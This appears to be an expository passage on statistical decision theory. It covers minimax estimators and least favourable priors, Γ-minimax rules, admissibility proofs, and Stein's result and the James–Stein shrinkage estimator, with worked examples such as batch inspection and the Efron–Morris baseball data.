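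Ritov replies that Savage's distribution need not express beliefs either, and the earlier example of prizes whose value depends on the event supports this. Ritov also argues that the axioms add little when the choice is between whole decision rules, because admissible rules are already almost Bayesian. This seems hasty, since the axioms would rule out the producer's inconsistent policy for the shop and the hospital even if no one added up the losses.

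Ritov also considers a person who applies the axioms only after seeing the data x. The axioms then require the person to use some distribution when choosing, but they do not connect it with the distribution the person would have used after different data, so it need not be the posterior from a fixed prior. Bayes' theorem follows only if the person also agrees to carry out the plan that seemed best before the data arrived, and a Bayesian has to defend that commitment as a separate principle.

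## Least favourable priors and minimax estimators

A minimax rule has the smallest worst-case risk of any rule. Finding one directly would mean comparing the worst-case risks of all rules, so statisticians usually look for a prior that makes the problem as hard as possible and check whether its Bayes rule is minimax.

### When a Bayes rule is minimax

Let W(δ) be the worst-case risk of a rule δ. An average can't exceed a maximum, so r(π, δ) ≤ W(δ) for every prior π. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, uses this inequality to prove the main theorem. Suppose that δ* is a Bayes rule for π and that its integrated risk equals its worst-case risk. Then for any other rule δ,

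W(δ) ≥ r(π, δ) ≥ r(π, δ*) = W(δ*).

The second inequality holds because δ* is a Bayes rule. No rule has a smaller worst case than δ*, so δ* is minimax.

The prior π is also least favourable, meaning that no other prior has a larger Bayes risk. Under another prior π′ the statistician could still use δ*, so the Bayes risk under π′ is at most r(π′, δ*), which in turn is at most W(δ*). The Bayes risk under π equals W(δ*), so it is at least as large as the Bayes risk under π′.

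If δ* is the only Bayes rule for π, the second inequality is strict and δ* is the only minimax rule. It is then also admissible, because any rule that dominated it would be minimax too.

The theorem requires the prior to put all its mass on values of θ where the risk of δ* is at its maximum. A Bayes rule with the same risk at every θ always meets this condition, but constant risk only where the prior has its mass is not enough. In the earlier example with three trials, the prior put half its mass on a success rate of 0 and half on a rate of 1. The estimates 0, ½, ½ and 1 have zero risk at both rates, but their risk at a rate of 0.2 is about 0.07, which is above the minimax risk of about 0.033 for three trials.

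A minimax estimator need not have constant risk, either. For a normal mean known to lie between −1 and 1, the earlier estimator tanh(X) is minimax because its risk is highest at the two ends, where its prior puts all its mass. For a mean known to lie between −M and M, with M large, *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* gives an approximate least favourable prior with density proportional to cos²(πθ/2M), which is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the ends.

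One can also prove that an estimator is minimax without using a prior, by showing that it is admissible and has constant risk. If such an estimator were not minimax, some other estimator would have a worst-case risk below that constant and would therefore dominate it, contradicting admissibility.

### The game against Nature

The theorem describes the solution of Wald's game between the statistician and Nature, in which the statistician tries to minimise the integrated risk and Nature tries to maximise it. If the statistician chooses a rule first, Nature can put all the prior mass where that rule's risk is highest, so the statistician can do no better than the minimax risk. If Nature chooses the prior first, the statistician replies with a Bayes rule, so Nature can do no better than the largest Bayes risk.

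The largest Bayes risk can't exceed the minimax risk, because moving second is never a disadvantage. The Bayes risk under any prior is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case risk of every rule. When the largest Bayes risk equals the minimax risk, a minimax rule and a least favourable prior form an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

*Existence of Maximin Priors and Statistical Minimax Theorems* (Delatte, 2026) gives general conditions for this equality when randomised rules are available. The set of actions must be compact, the distributions of the data must have densities with respect to a common measure, and the loss must be lower semicontinuous in the action, which means it cannot jump upward in the limit. For estimates on the whole real line, adding a point at infinity with infinite loss makes the set of actions compact. These conditions also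 guarantee that a minimax rule exists.

Delatte's conditions don't guarantee a least favourable prior. Most textbooks follow Wald and assume a finite or compact set of states and a continuous loss, which usually ensures that both a least favourable prior and a minimax rule exist. Le Cam proved a more general theorem in 1955 that allows unbounded states. If a least favourable prior exists under Delatte's conditions, every minimax rule is a Bayes rule for it, but not every such Bayes rule is minimax.

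### The batch inspection

In the batch problem, a prior is a single number p, the probability that a batch is bad. The Bayes risk is the smallest of 10p for "always ship", 0.2 + 0.8p for "hold if flagged" and 1 − p for "always hold". As p increases from 0, the Bayes risk rises until p = 4/9, where the last two rules both have integrated risk 5/9, and then it falls. The least favourable prior is therefore p = 4/9.

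Under this prior, a flagged batch is bad with probability 0.78, so the producer should hold it. An unflagged batch is bad with probability 1/11, the threshold at which shipping and holding have equal posterior risk. The producer can therefore hold an unflagged batch with any probability q and still follow a Bayes rule. The risk is 0.2 + 0.8q for a good batch and 1 − q for a bad one. Both equal 5/9 when q = 4/9.

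The minimax rule is therefore to hold every flagged batch and hold an unflagged one with probability 4/9. Its constant risk of 5/9 is lower than the worst-case risk of 0.6 for the fair coin toss considered earlier.

The prior probability of 4/9 gives the two rules the same integrated risk, while the holding probability of 4/9 gives the producer the same risk in both states. The two probabilities are equal because the risks of the two rules, (0.2, 1) and (1, 0), form a symmetric table. If shipping a bad batch cost 20 instead of 10, the least favourable probability would be 2/7 and the holding probability 9/14.

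Randomisation is necessary because Nature can counter each fixed rule. If the producer always holds, Nature sends a good batch, and if the producer uses "hold if flagged", Nature sends a bad one, so the risk is 1 in both cases. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, make the same point with the game matching pennies, where any fixed choice can lose every time but a coin toss breaks even on average.

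The minimax choice among a few separate actions doesn't always require randomisation. In an example from *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*, a commuter's costs depend on the weather. Driving costs 3 in rain and 5 in sun, public transport costs 5 and 2, and cycling costs 8 and 0. The minimax choice is to drive with probability 3/5 and otherwise take public transport, which has an expected cost of 3.8 in either weather. But if the commuter measures regret instead, public transport has a loss of 2 in either weather. It is also the Bayes choice when rain and sun are equally likely, so it is minimax without randomisation.

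Randomisation is also unnecessary for estimation under squared error, because the loss is convex. In *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*, Hodges and Lehmann (1950) dropped the usual restriction to unbiased estimators and found explicit minimax estimators for several problems under this loss.

### A proportion

Let X be the number of successes in n trials with success probability θ. Under a beta prior with parameters a and b, the posterior mean is (X + a)/(n + a + b), and its risk is

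[a² + (n − 2a(a + b))θ + ((a + b)² − n)θ²] / (n + a + b)².

The risk is constant if the coefficients of θ and θ² are both zero. This requires a + b = √n and a = √n/2, so b is also √n/2. The resulting estimator is

(X + √n/2)/(n + √n),

and its risk is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) at every θ. It is a Bayes estimator with constant risk, so it is minimax, and the beta prior is least favourable.

With 100 trials, the minimax estimator is (X + 5)/110, as if the statistician had seen ten more trials with five successes. Its risk is 0.00207, compared with a maximum of 0.0025 for X/n. But X/n reaches this maximum only at θ = ½, and it has the lower risk when θ is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. At θ = 0.1, the risk of X/n is 0.0009, less than half the minimax risk. Averaged over a uniform prior, the risk of X/n is 0.00167, and that of the minimax estimator is 24% higher.

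The minimax estimator's advantage shrinks as the number of trials grows. With 10,000 trials it has the lower risk only when θ is between about 0.43 and 0.57, and even at ½ its risk is only 2% lower.

The least favourable prior is not unique. The posterior mean depends on the prior only through its first n + 1 moments (the averages of θ, θ² and so on), so Hoff points out that any prior with the same moments gives the same estimator. With one trial, for example, the beta prior, whose parameters are both ½, has the same first two moments as a prior with half its mass at 0.146 and half at 0.854. Both priors give the estimates ¼ after a failure and ¾ after a success.

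The result also depends on the loss. Dividing squared error by θ(1 − θ), for θ strictly between 0 and 1, gives X/n a risk of 1/n everywhere. X/n is also the Bayes estimator for a uniform prior under this loss, as shown earlier, so it is now minimax and the uniform prior is least favourable. The risk of (X + 5)/110 under the new loss grows without bound as θ approaches 0 or 1. At θ = 0.01 it is about 21 times that of X/n.

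The same estimator is also minimax under ordinary squared error when each observation can be any number between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of a questionnaire that a respondent completes, and the aim is to estimate the mean. For a given mean θ, the variance is at most θ(1 − θ), and only observations that are all 0 or 1 reach this limit. Replacing X by the sum of the observations therefore gives an estimator whose worst-case risk is no higher than in the original problem. Allowing more distributions cannot lower any other estimator's worst-case risk, so this one remains minimax.

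### Comparing two proportions

Subtracting one minimax estimator from another need not give a minimax estimator of the difference, whereas posterior means can always be subtracted in this way. Suppose two groups of 100 patients receive different treatments, and we want to estimate the difference between their recovery rates. Subtracting the second group's minimax estimate from the first's gives the observed difference multiplied by 100/110, or 0.909. If the first treatment cures everyone and the second no one, this estimate is always 0.909 when the true difference is 1, so its squared-error risk is 0.0083. The observed difference has a worst-case risk of 0.005.

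Hoff derives the minimax estimator, which multiplies the observed difference by √(2n)/(√(2n) + 1), or 0.934 when n = 100. Its risk depends only on the sum of the two recovery rates and is highest, at 0.0044, when the sum is 1. The least favourable prior puts all its mass on pairs of rates that sum to 1, such as 30% and 70%. The risk is lower for all other pairs, so this is another minimax estimator whose risk is not constant.

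### A normal mean and sequences of priors

The estimator X of a normal mean has constant risk, but it is not a Bayes estimator for any prior, so the theorem does not apply. A sequence of priors can replace the single prior. Suppose that the priors π₁, π₂, … have Bayes risks r₁, r₂, … that converge to r, and that an estimator δ has worst-case risk r. For any other estimator δ′ and every k,

W(δ′) ≥ r(π_k, δ′) ≥ r_k.

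Letting k grow gives W(δ′) ≥ r = W(δ), so δ is minimax. The sequence is called least favourable because no prior has a Bayes risk above r.

If X is normal with variance 1 and its mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance k², the Bayes risk is k²/(k² + 1). As k grows, this converges to 1, the risk of X, so X is minimax. By the same argument, the average of n observations with variance σ² is minimax, with risk σ²/n.

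The argument works in any dimension. Suppose X has d independent normal components with variance 1 and unknown means, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors. Independent normal priors with variance k² have a Bayes risk of dk²/(k² + 1), which converges to d, the risk of X, as k grows. So X is minimax for every d, although other minimax estimators dominate it when d ≥ 3.

The theorem requires the Bayes risks to converge to the estimator's worst-case risk, which convergence of the Bayes estimators alone does not guarantee. The estimator X + 1 from the earlier example is also a limit of Bayes estimators, but their Bayes risks converge to 1 and its risk is 2, so the theorem does not show that X + 1 is minimax.

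No prior is least favourable for an unrestricted normal mean. X has integrated risk 1 under every prior but is never a Bayes estimator, so every prior has a Bayes risk below 1. Spreading the prior more widely can always raise the Bayes risk slightly.

If the variance is unknown but at most M, the sample average is still minimax, with worst-case risk M/n. Its formula doesn't involve M, so using it doesn't require knowing M. The average also has risk at most M/n for non-normal data with the same limit on the variance, so by the same reasoning as for observations between 0 and 1, it is minimax for estimating the mean over all distributions with variance at most M.

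### Finding minimax rules by computer

Few problems have such convenient formulas. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) reduces an estimation problem to finitely many states and computes the estimates numerically, minimising a number t subject to the risk being at most t in every state. For the batch problem, with flagged batches held, the conditions would be 0.2 + 0.8q ≤ t and 1 − q ≤ t. Alternatively, a computer can search for the prior with the largest Bayes risk and then calculate the Bayes estimator for that prior.

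An approximate version of the second method can fail badly. Suppose a computer returns 0.44 as the least favourable probability of a bad batch, instead of 4/9. The Bayes risk at 0.44 is 0.552, close to the maximum of 0.556. But the only Bayes rule at 0.44 is "hold if flagged", whose worst-case risk is 1. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues find the same problem in a treatment-choice example, and warn that a Bayes rule for a nearly least favourable prior need not be nearly minimax.

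Their own method searches for the mixture of rules directly, using the Hedge algorithm from game theory. Hedge repeatedly finds the state that is worst for the current mixture and reduces the weight on rules that do badly there. With I rules whose risks lie between 0 and M, about 2M² ln(I)/ε² rounds guarantee a worst-case risk within ε of the best mixture's. For the two batch rules, with risks between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.01 takes 13,863 rounds. This is far more work than solving one equation, but the number of rounds does not depend on the number of states.

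They applied the method to the choice of sites for testing a new policy, where the results must inform decisions at other sites. Choosing every site with equal probability was generally not close to minimax. The algorithm gave more weight to some sites according to their characteristics, and in some cases it chose the most representative site almost every time.

### Guarding against improbable states

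The main criticism of the minimax criterion is that it protects against the worst state however improbable that state is. The batch problem shows how much this protection can increase the integrated risk.

| Share of bad batches | Always ship | Hold if flagged | Always hold | Minimax rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 4/9 | 4.44 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
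| 70% | 7.00 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The minimax rule holds back 5/9 of all good batches. A factory where 1% of batches are bad would therefore hold back more than half of its good output, and its expected loss would be over five times that of shipping everything. The rule makes more sense when the producer has no idea how common bad batches are, or when a hostile supplier can see the inspection rule and adjust deliveries to exploit it. In most problems, however, the state of the world does not depend on the rule the statistician chooses.

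Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, suggest judging a minimax rule after the data arrive by asking whether it is reasonable to act as if the posterior from its least favourable prior were true. The rule is Bayes for that prior, so its action is optimal under that posterior. For example, if a drug causes a side effect in 2 of 100 patients, the minimax estimate of the rate is 7/110, or 6.4%. This estimate adds ten imaginary patients to the data, five of them with the side effect, and someone studying a rare side effect would have little reason to accept that addition.

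Like the prior implied by a fixed 5% test, the least favourable prior changes with the sample size, which a prior representing beliefs should not do. For a proportion, it is a beta distribution whose parameters are both 5 with 100 trials and both 50 with 10,000, so it becomes more concentrated around ½ as the planned sample grows.

### A set of plausible priors

A compromise is to take the worst case only over priors that seem plausible. Let Γ be a set of priors. A Γ-minimax rule minimises the largest integrated risk r(π, δ) over all π in Γ. It is a Bayes rule if Γ contains only one prior and a minimax rule if Γ contains every prior. The tutorial *Γ-Minimax* motivates the approach by arguing that a single prior is difficult to specify exactly.

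Suppose the producer's records suggest that between 5% and 20% of batches are bad. The Bayes risk increases over this range, so the least favourable prior in the set is 20%. Its Bayes rule, "hold if flagged", has an integrated risk of 0.24 at 5% and 0.36 at 20%. This rule is therefore Γ-minimax, with a worst case of 0.36 instead of 0.56, and the producer no longer needs to randomise. But if the range includes 4/9, the Γ-minimax rule is the ordinary minimax rule, so a wide range may give no improvement.

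For continuous parameters, the set of priors can be defined by a few facts about the prior. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) describes sets defined by limits on prior moments or on the probability that a quantity lies in a given interval. In the normal mean problem, let Γ contain every prior under which θ² averages at most 1. The risk of X/2 is ¼ + θ²/4, so its integrated risk is at most ½ under any prior in Γ. The normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1 belongs to Γ and has a Bayes risk of ½, so no estimator can have a smaller maximum integrated risk over Γ, and X/2 is Γ-minimax. Someone who uses X/2 therefore has to justify only the limit on the average of θ², not the normal shape of the prior.

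Unlike a Bayes rule, a Γ-minimax rule chosen before seeing the data need not give the best action afterwards. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) distinguishes the Γ-minimax rule from a conditional version, which updates every prior in the set and then chooses the action with the smallest worst-case posterior risk. The two versions agree when the set contains only one prior.

Suppose the producer thinks the share of bad batches is between 5% and 60%. This range includes a share of 4/9, so the best plan holds an unflagged batch with probability 4/9. After the test raises no flag, the updated probability that the batch is bad is between 0.7% and 15.8%. Holding it with probability 10/11 now gives an expected loss of 10/11 whether the batch is good or bad, and no other choice has a smaller worst-case expected loss over the updated range. The producer therefore now prefers to hold the batch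 with probability 10/11 instead of the planned 4/9.

The two answers differ because the plan also counts the losses from holding good batches that the test flags, which are irrelevant once a batch has passed. A producer who can write binding instructions for the inspectors can follow the original plan, but one who decides batch by batch has a reason to abandon it.

Applying the conditional version to the set of all priors is worse still. Lim and Park observe that if every state could have produced the data, updating all possible priors gives back all possible priors, so nothing is learned. In the batch problem, the producer would hold every batch with probability 10/11, whatever the test result. Lim and Park propose criteria that avoid the conflict between plan and action by combining beliefs about which data will appear with any chosen method for acting on those data. These criteria need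 no prior on θ but require a probability distribution for the data, and a statistician who chose the minimax criterion to avoid priors may be equally unwilling to provide one.

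## Improper priors and Stein's result on estimating several means

Let X have d independent normal components with variance 1 and unknown means θ = (θ₁, …, θ_d), and let the loss be the sum of the squared errors. The estimator X has risk d at every θ. As with a single mean, it is minimax and is the generalised Bayes estimator for a flat prior. It is not a Bayes estimator, however, so the proof that Bayes rules are admissible does not cover it. X is admissible when there are one or two means and inadmissible when there are three or more.

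### Blyth's method in one dimension

A sequence of proper priors can stand in for the flat one. Give θ the weight exp(−|θ|²/2τ²), where |θ|² is the sum of the squared means. This is a normal prior with variance τ² for each mean, rescaled as before to have height 1 at θ = 0. Without the rescaling, the integrated risk of X exceeds the Bayes risk by d/(1 + τ²). The rescaling multiplies this excess by the total mass of the weighting, which gives

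d (2π)^(d/2) τᵈ/(1 + τ²).

| τ | Excess for one mean | Excess for two means | Excess for three means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.248 | 12.4 | 468 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 12.6 | 4,724 |
| 1,000 | 0.0025 | 12.6 | 47,249 |

For one mean the excess tends to zero, which proves that X is admissible. Suppose some estimator δ dominates X. Risk functions are continuous in this problem, so there is an ε > 0 and an interval of length ℓ on which the risk of δ is below 1 − ε. When τ is large, the weight is close to 1 on the whole interval, so the integrated risk of δ is lower than that of X by at least nearly εℓ. But no estimator can improve on X by more than the excess, which tends to zero, so δ cannot exist.

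For example, suppose an estimator had risk at most 0.99 for θ between −5 and 5 and at most 1 elsewhere. With τ = 100, its integrated risk would be at least 0.0999 below that of X, but the largest possible improvement is 0.025, so no such estimator exists.

*On Minimax Statistical Decision Procedures and their Admissibility* (Blyth, 1951) introduced this way of proving admissibility. It also treated problems where the statistician pays for each observation and where the loss is any nondecreasing function of absolute error.

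The proof needs the prior's height at zero to stay fixed. X is extended Bayes in every dimension, since its excess integrated risk, d/(1 + τ²), always tends to zero as τ grows. But the probability that a proper normal prior gives to any fixed region also tends to zero, in proportion to 1/τᵈ, and so does the reduction in integrated risk from an improvement there. The proof works only if the excess shrinks faster than this probability. With one mean it does, because 1/τ² shrinks faster than 1/τ.

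### Two means

With two means, the excess converges to 4π, or about 12.6, so normal priors do not settle the question, though other priors might. Duanmu and colleagues showed that Blyth's method can prove any admissible rule admissible, given suitable priors.

For two means, a suitable weighting falls off extremely slowly. Let k(θ) equal 1 within distance 1 of the origin, 1 − log|θ|/log n between distances 1 and n, and 0 beyond, and use k² as the weighting. If n is a million, k is still ½ at a distance of 1,000. Johnstone (2019), in *Larry Brown’s Work on Admissibility*, explains an argument by Lawrence Brown that bounds the excess by a constant times the integral of the squared slope of k. In the plane this integral is

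∫₁ⁿ (1/(r log n))² 2πr dr = 2π/log n,

which tends to zero, though it is still about 0.45 when n is a million. In three dimensions, no function that falls from 1 on the unit sphere to 0 far away can make the corresponding integral smaller than 4π. Every weighting then leaves a gap that does not close.

Brown's 1971 paper connected this difference with random motion. In the plane, a particle that starts outside the unit disc and moves at random is certain to enter the disc eventually. In three dimensions, a particle that starts at distance 2 from the origin reaches the unit ball with probability only ½. Each prior has its own version of this random motion, with a drift equal to the difference between the estimate and the observation. Under certain conditions, the generalised Bayes estimator is admissible exactly when the particle is certain to return. Maruyama and Strawderman (2021), in *A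 Review of Brown 1971 (in)admissibility results*, say the paper almost completely settled which estimators of a normal mean are admissible under this loss.

The original proof for two means used no priors. It is in Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, and it starts from the symmetry of the problem. If any estimator dominates X, averaging it over all rotations gives one that also dominates X and has a bias of the form −h(t)θ/t, where t = |θ|². The information inequality, which bounds an estimator's variance from below in terms of its bias, then requires

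h(t)² ≤ 4t h′(t).

If h is positive at some t₀, dividing by 4t h² and integrating from t₀ to t₁ gives

¼ log(t₁/t₀) ≤ 1/h(t₀) − 1/h(t₁) < 1/h(t₀).

The left side grows without limit as t₁ increases, so this is impossible. A similar argument with t₁ near zero rules out negative values. The bias must therefore be zero, and an unbiased estimator cannot have risk below 2.

### Three or more means

Stein gave a geometric reason to doubt X as an estimate of θ when d is large. The average of |X|² is |θ|² + d, so the observed point usually lies further from the origin than the true one. With 100 means and |θ|² = 100, |X|² averages 200. Someone who sees |X|² = 200 can be fairly sure that |θ|² is near 100, so X is probably too long. Multiplying X by a factor below 1 pulls the estimate towards the origin. The best factor is about (|X|² − d)/|X|², here ½, which lowers the total risk from 100 to about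 50.

The argument never uses the location of the origin, which the statistician may put anywhere before seeing the data. Stein proved that for every d ≥ 3 the estimator

(1 − b/(a + |X|²))X

dominates X if b is small enough and a large enough. The result surprised Stein too. He thanked John Tukey and Herbert Robbins for helping to break down "my conviction that the usual procedure must be admissible".

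An explicit version followed in 1961 from James and Stein, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*. The James–Stein estimator is

(1 − (d − 2)/|X|²)X.

The constant d − 2 also has a Bayesian explanation. If each mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ², the Bayes estimator multiplies X by 1 − 1/(1 + τ²). Under this prior, (d − 2)/|X|² averages exactly 1/(1 + τ²). The James–Stein estimator thus uses the data to estimate how far to shrink, and it achieves a fraction (d − 2)/d of the reduction in integrated risk available to someone who knows τ, or 80% for ten means.

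### The risk of the James–Stein estimator

James and Stein obtained the risk from a long calculation with the distribution of |X|². Stein later found a shorter method, based on integration by parts. If φ is the standard normal density, the derivative of φ(x − θ) is −(x − θ)φ(x − θ). Integrating by parts in one coordinate therefore gives

E[(X_i − θ_i) g_i(X)] = E[∂g_i/∂x_i]

for any function g_i that is smooth enough and does not grow too fast. The left side involves the unknown θ_i explicitly, while the right side is the average of something we can compute from the data.

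Write the estimator as X − g(X), with g(x) = b x/|x|² for some constant b. Expanding the square gives a risk of

d − 2E[Σ (X_i − θ_i) g_i(X)] + E[|g(X)|²].

The derivatives of the components of x/|x|² add up to d/|x|² − 2/|x|², or (d − 2)/|x|². The identity turns the middle term into −2b(d − 2)E[1/|X|²], and the last term is b²E[1/|X|²]. The risk is therefore

d − [2b(d − 2) − b²] E[1/|X|²].

This is below d at every θ whenever b is between 0 and 2(d − 2), and it is lowest when b = d − 2. The estimator with this constant has risk

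R(θ) = d − (d − 2)² E[1/|X|²].

The dimension matters because 1/|X|² has a finite average only when d is at least 3. At θ = 0 this average is 1/(d − 2), so the James–Stein estimator has risk d − (d − 2) = 2 for every such d. With ten means, X has risk 10.

| Value of each of the ten means | Risk of X | Risk of the James–Stein estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 6.21 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.62 |
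| 3 | 10 | 9.33 |

The reduction in risk is largest when the true means are close to the chosen origin and shrinks as they move away, but it never becomes negative. Stein showed in 1956 that no estimator that treats all directions alike can achieve a reduction asymptotically greater than (d − 2)²/|θ|² far from the origin. The James–Stein estimator reaches this limit.

The result also holds when the variance is unknown. If an independent sum of squares S with n degrees of freedom can be used to estimate the variance, James and Stein replace d − 2 by (d − 2)S/(n + 2). Maruyama (2026), in *Minimax Simple Bayes Estimators of a Normal Variance*, gives an equally simple generalised Bayes estimator for this case that also dominates X. James and Stein also state a similar result without assuming normality, for any distribution of uncorrelated errors with bounded fourth moments.

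### The baseball test

Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the method on data for which the correct answers later became known. Statisticians had been slow to adopt the method, and Tukey had said in 1972 that the improvement would not exceed ten percent in practice. Efron and Morris took the batting averages (the proportion of times at bat that end in a hit) of 18 major league baseball players after their first 45 times at bat in 1970. They used these to predict each player's average for the rest of the season.

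Efron and Morris included Roberto Clemente because he was an unusually good hitter, whose average would be hard for a shrinkage method to handle. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 times at bat on either of two dates. A transformation of the averages gave each observation a variance close to 1. They shrank towards the average of the 18 players instead of a point chosen in advance, which replaces d − 2 with d − 3 in the formula. The formula moved each player's transformed average 79% of the way to the group average.

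The total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates, a reduction of 71%. The shrunken estimate was closer for 15 of the 18 players. Clemente, one of the other three, had an early average of .400 and a shrunken estimate of .290, and he hit .346 over the rest of the season.

This is good evidence that the gain can be large in practice. The figure of 17.56 is close to the 18 expected for the unshrunken averages under the normal model, so the comparison did not depend on an unlucky start to the season. The averages for the rest of the season are also noisy measures of ability, and Efron and Morris point out that this makes the advantage of shrinkage look smaller than it is. But 18 players in the same leagues are likely to have similar abilities, so their average was a good target. The same formula would usually reduce the error much less if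 applied to 18 unrelated quantities.

### Single components and other losses

Clemente's estimate illustrates a problem Stein described in 1956. The presence of other unknown means does not make any one mean easier to estimate, so an estimator with lower total risk must have higher risk for some components at some values of θ.

Suppose that one of 100 means is 10 and the other 99 are 0. The shrinkage factor is then about ½, so the estimate of the large mean is about 5. Its squared error is about 25, compared with a risk of 1 without shrinkage. The squared errors of the other 99 components total about 25, so the overall squared error is about 50, compared with about 100 for X. Stein thought that so much error in one component might be "intolerable" for some purposes, and recommended dividing a very large set of means into groups before shrinking.

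Efron and Morris report that the risk for a single component can reach about d/4 times the risk without shrinkage, with a maximum of 4.60 for 18 components. Their remedy limits how far the formula may move any estimate from its observation. In the baseball data, a limit of 0.68 standard deviations cuts the maximum risk for one component to 1.52 while keeping 80% of the theoretical saving. The limit raises Clemente's estimate to .351, close to the .346 he achieved, although the total squared error for all players rises from 5.01 to about 5.8.

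The size of the gain also depends on the loss. Stein warned that little or no improvement might be possible if the loss is the largest of the individual errors instead of their sum of squares. Brown showed in 1966 that some improvement is possible for this loss when d ≥ 3, and for a wide class of convex losses that depend only on the errors, but the proof does not guarantee that the improvement is large. James and Stein had already proved that X is still inadmissible when the loss is a smooth, increasing, concave function of the total squared error. Such a loss can be bounded, so the result does not depend on the unbounded growth of squared error.

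Stein's result does not hold under every loss. If only the error in θ₁ matters, the problem reduces to estimating one mean. Johnstone describes a less obvious case, in which each squared error is weighted by (1 + θ_i²)^(r/2) divided by the sum of these terms over all the means. X is then admissible when d is below (2 − r)/(1 − r) and inadmissible when d is above it. This boundary is 2 when r = 0, as in Stein's result, but 6 when r = 0.8. When r is 1 or more, X is admissible for any number of means. When r is positive, the loss gives the most weight to errors in the means farthest from zero, which shrinkage tends to make worse.

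### Which priors beat X

Since the flat prior fails in three or more dimensions, a Bayesian needs to know which other priors succeed. A formula for the posterior mean helps to answer this. Let m(x) = ∫ φ(x − θ) π(θ) dθ be the marginal density of the data, where φ now denotes the d-dimensional normal density. Differentiating under the integral gives

∇m(x) = ∫ (θ − x) φ(x − θ) π(θ) dθ = m(x)(E[θ | x] − x),

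where ∇ is the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives. The Bayes estimate is therefore

E[θ | x] = x + ∇ log m(x).

A Bayes estimate shifts the observation in the direction in which m, the marginal density of the data under the prior, increases. Under a flat prior, m is constant, so there is no shrinkage. A normal prior with variance τ² gives log m a slope of −x/(1 + τ²), which produces the usual linear shrinkage.

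Applying Stein's identity to this formula shows that the risk of the Bayes estimator minus that of X is the average of

2∇²m/m − |∇m|²/m² = 4∇²√m/√m,

where ∇² is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in each coordinate. The second term on the left can only lower the risk. So the estimator does at least as well as X everywhere if ∇²m ≤ 0 at every x. Such a function m is superharmonic, meaning that its value at any point is at least its average over any sphere centred there. The right side gives a weaker condition, that the square root of m is superharmonic.

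In one dimension a superharmonic function is concave, and a positive concave function on the whole line must be constant. Every positive superharmonic function on the whole plane is also constant. So in one or two dimensions, only X itself meets either condition. In three or more dimensions, |x|^(2−d) is a nonconstant positive superharmonic function. Its Laplacian is zero everywhere except at the origin, where the function is infinite. Using it as m gives log m the gradient −(d − 2)x/|x|², which reproduces the James–Stein estimator. No prior produces exactly this m, because a marginal density is smooth and finite at the origin.

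Using the same function as a prior, π(θ) = |θ|^(2−d), does give a smooth marginal. The marginal of this prior, called the harmonic prior, is superharmonic, so its generalised Bayes estimator dominates X. Maruyama (2007) proves in *An admissibility proof using an adaptive sequence of smoother proper priors* that the estimator is also admissible. The prior is improper, but it avoids the failure of the flat prior by giving less weight to distant values of θ.

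### Proper priors from five dimensions

A proper prior, unlike an improper one, always gives an admissible estimator here. But no proper prior has a superharmonic marginal, because a positive superharmonic function cannot decay faster than |x|^(2−d) and so has infinite total mass. For proper priors, minimaxity has to be proved from the weaker condition that the square root of the marginal is superharmonic.

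Suppose a smooth, symmetric prior falls in proportion to |θ|^(−c) far from the origin. For large x, the estimate is approximately (1 − c/|x|²)x, and the risk calculation for the constant b applies with b = c. The estimator can have lower risk than X when |θ| is large only if c is no more than 2(d − 2). The prior is proper only if c is greater than d. The estimator is admissible only if c is at least d − 2, according to Brown's tests, which Johnstone summarises.

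| Number of means | Admissible | Low enough risk far out | Proper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | c ≥ 1 | c ≤ 2 | c > 3 |
| 4 | c ≥ 2 | c ≤ 4 | c > 4 |
| 5 | c ≥ 3 | c ≤ 6 | c > 5 |
| 10 | c ≥ 8 | c ≤ 16 | c > 10 |

With three or four means, a prior with enough mass in its tails to protect against distant values of θ is improper. With five means, any c with 5 < c ≤ 6 meets all the requirements. The harmonic prior has c = d − 2, the smallest value that gives an admissible estimator.

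William Strawderman constructed proper priors of this kind in 1971. In his construction, λ has density (1 − α)λ^(−α) between 0 and 1, where 0 ≤ α < 1, and given λ, each mean has a normal prior with variance (1 − λ)/λ. Values of λ near zero produce very large variances, which give the mixture heavy tails, with c = d + 2 − 2α. The requirement c ≤ 2(d − 2) becomes α ≥ 3 − d/2. For five means, α must be at least ½, and for six or more, any allowed α works. For four means, α would have to be at least 1, and the density of λ would then have infinite mass.

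### Several possible targets

All these estimators reduce risk most when θ is near the origin, or near whichever other target the statistician chooses. The statistician may have several plausible targets. For example, a forecaster might expect next year's sales in ten shops to resemble either last year's figures or those from before a price change, without knowing which.

The natural Bayesian approach is to centre a prior at each target and mix these priors. The estimate is then a weighted average of the single-target estimates, with more weight on targets that fit the data better. If the marginals are all superharmonic, their mixture is too, so the combined estimator's risk is no greater than that of X at any value of the means. But the priors must then be improper, and the weights cannot be probabilities that a given target is right.

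Bhagwat, Strawderman and George (2026), in *Proper Bayes minimax multiple shrinkage estimation*, gave the first construction of a minimax multiple shrinkage estimator from proper priors. This was difficult because the square root of a sum of functions need not be superharmonic, even when the square root of each function is. They cover the space with two overlapping regions. In the region that contains all the targets, they make the priors flat enough for each marginal to be superharmonic, so the sum and its square root are superharmonic there too. Far from every target, the single-target estimates all shrink in nearly the same direction, and the terms that could prevent minimaxity stay small enough not to.

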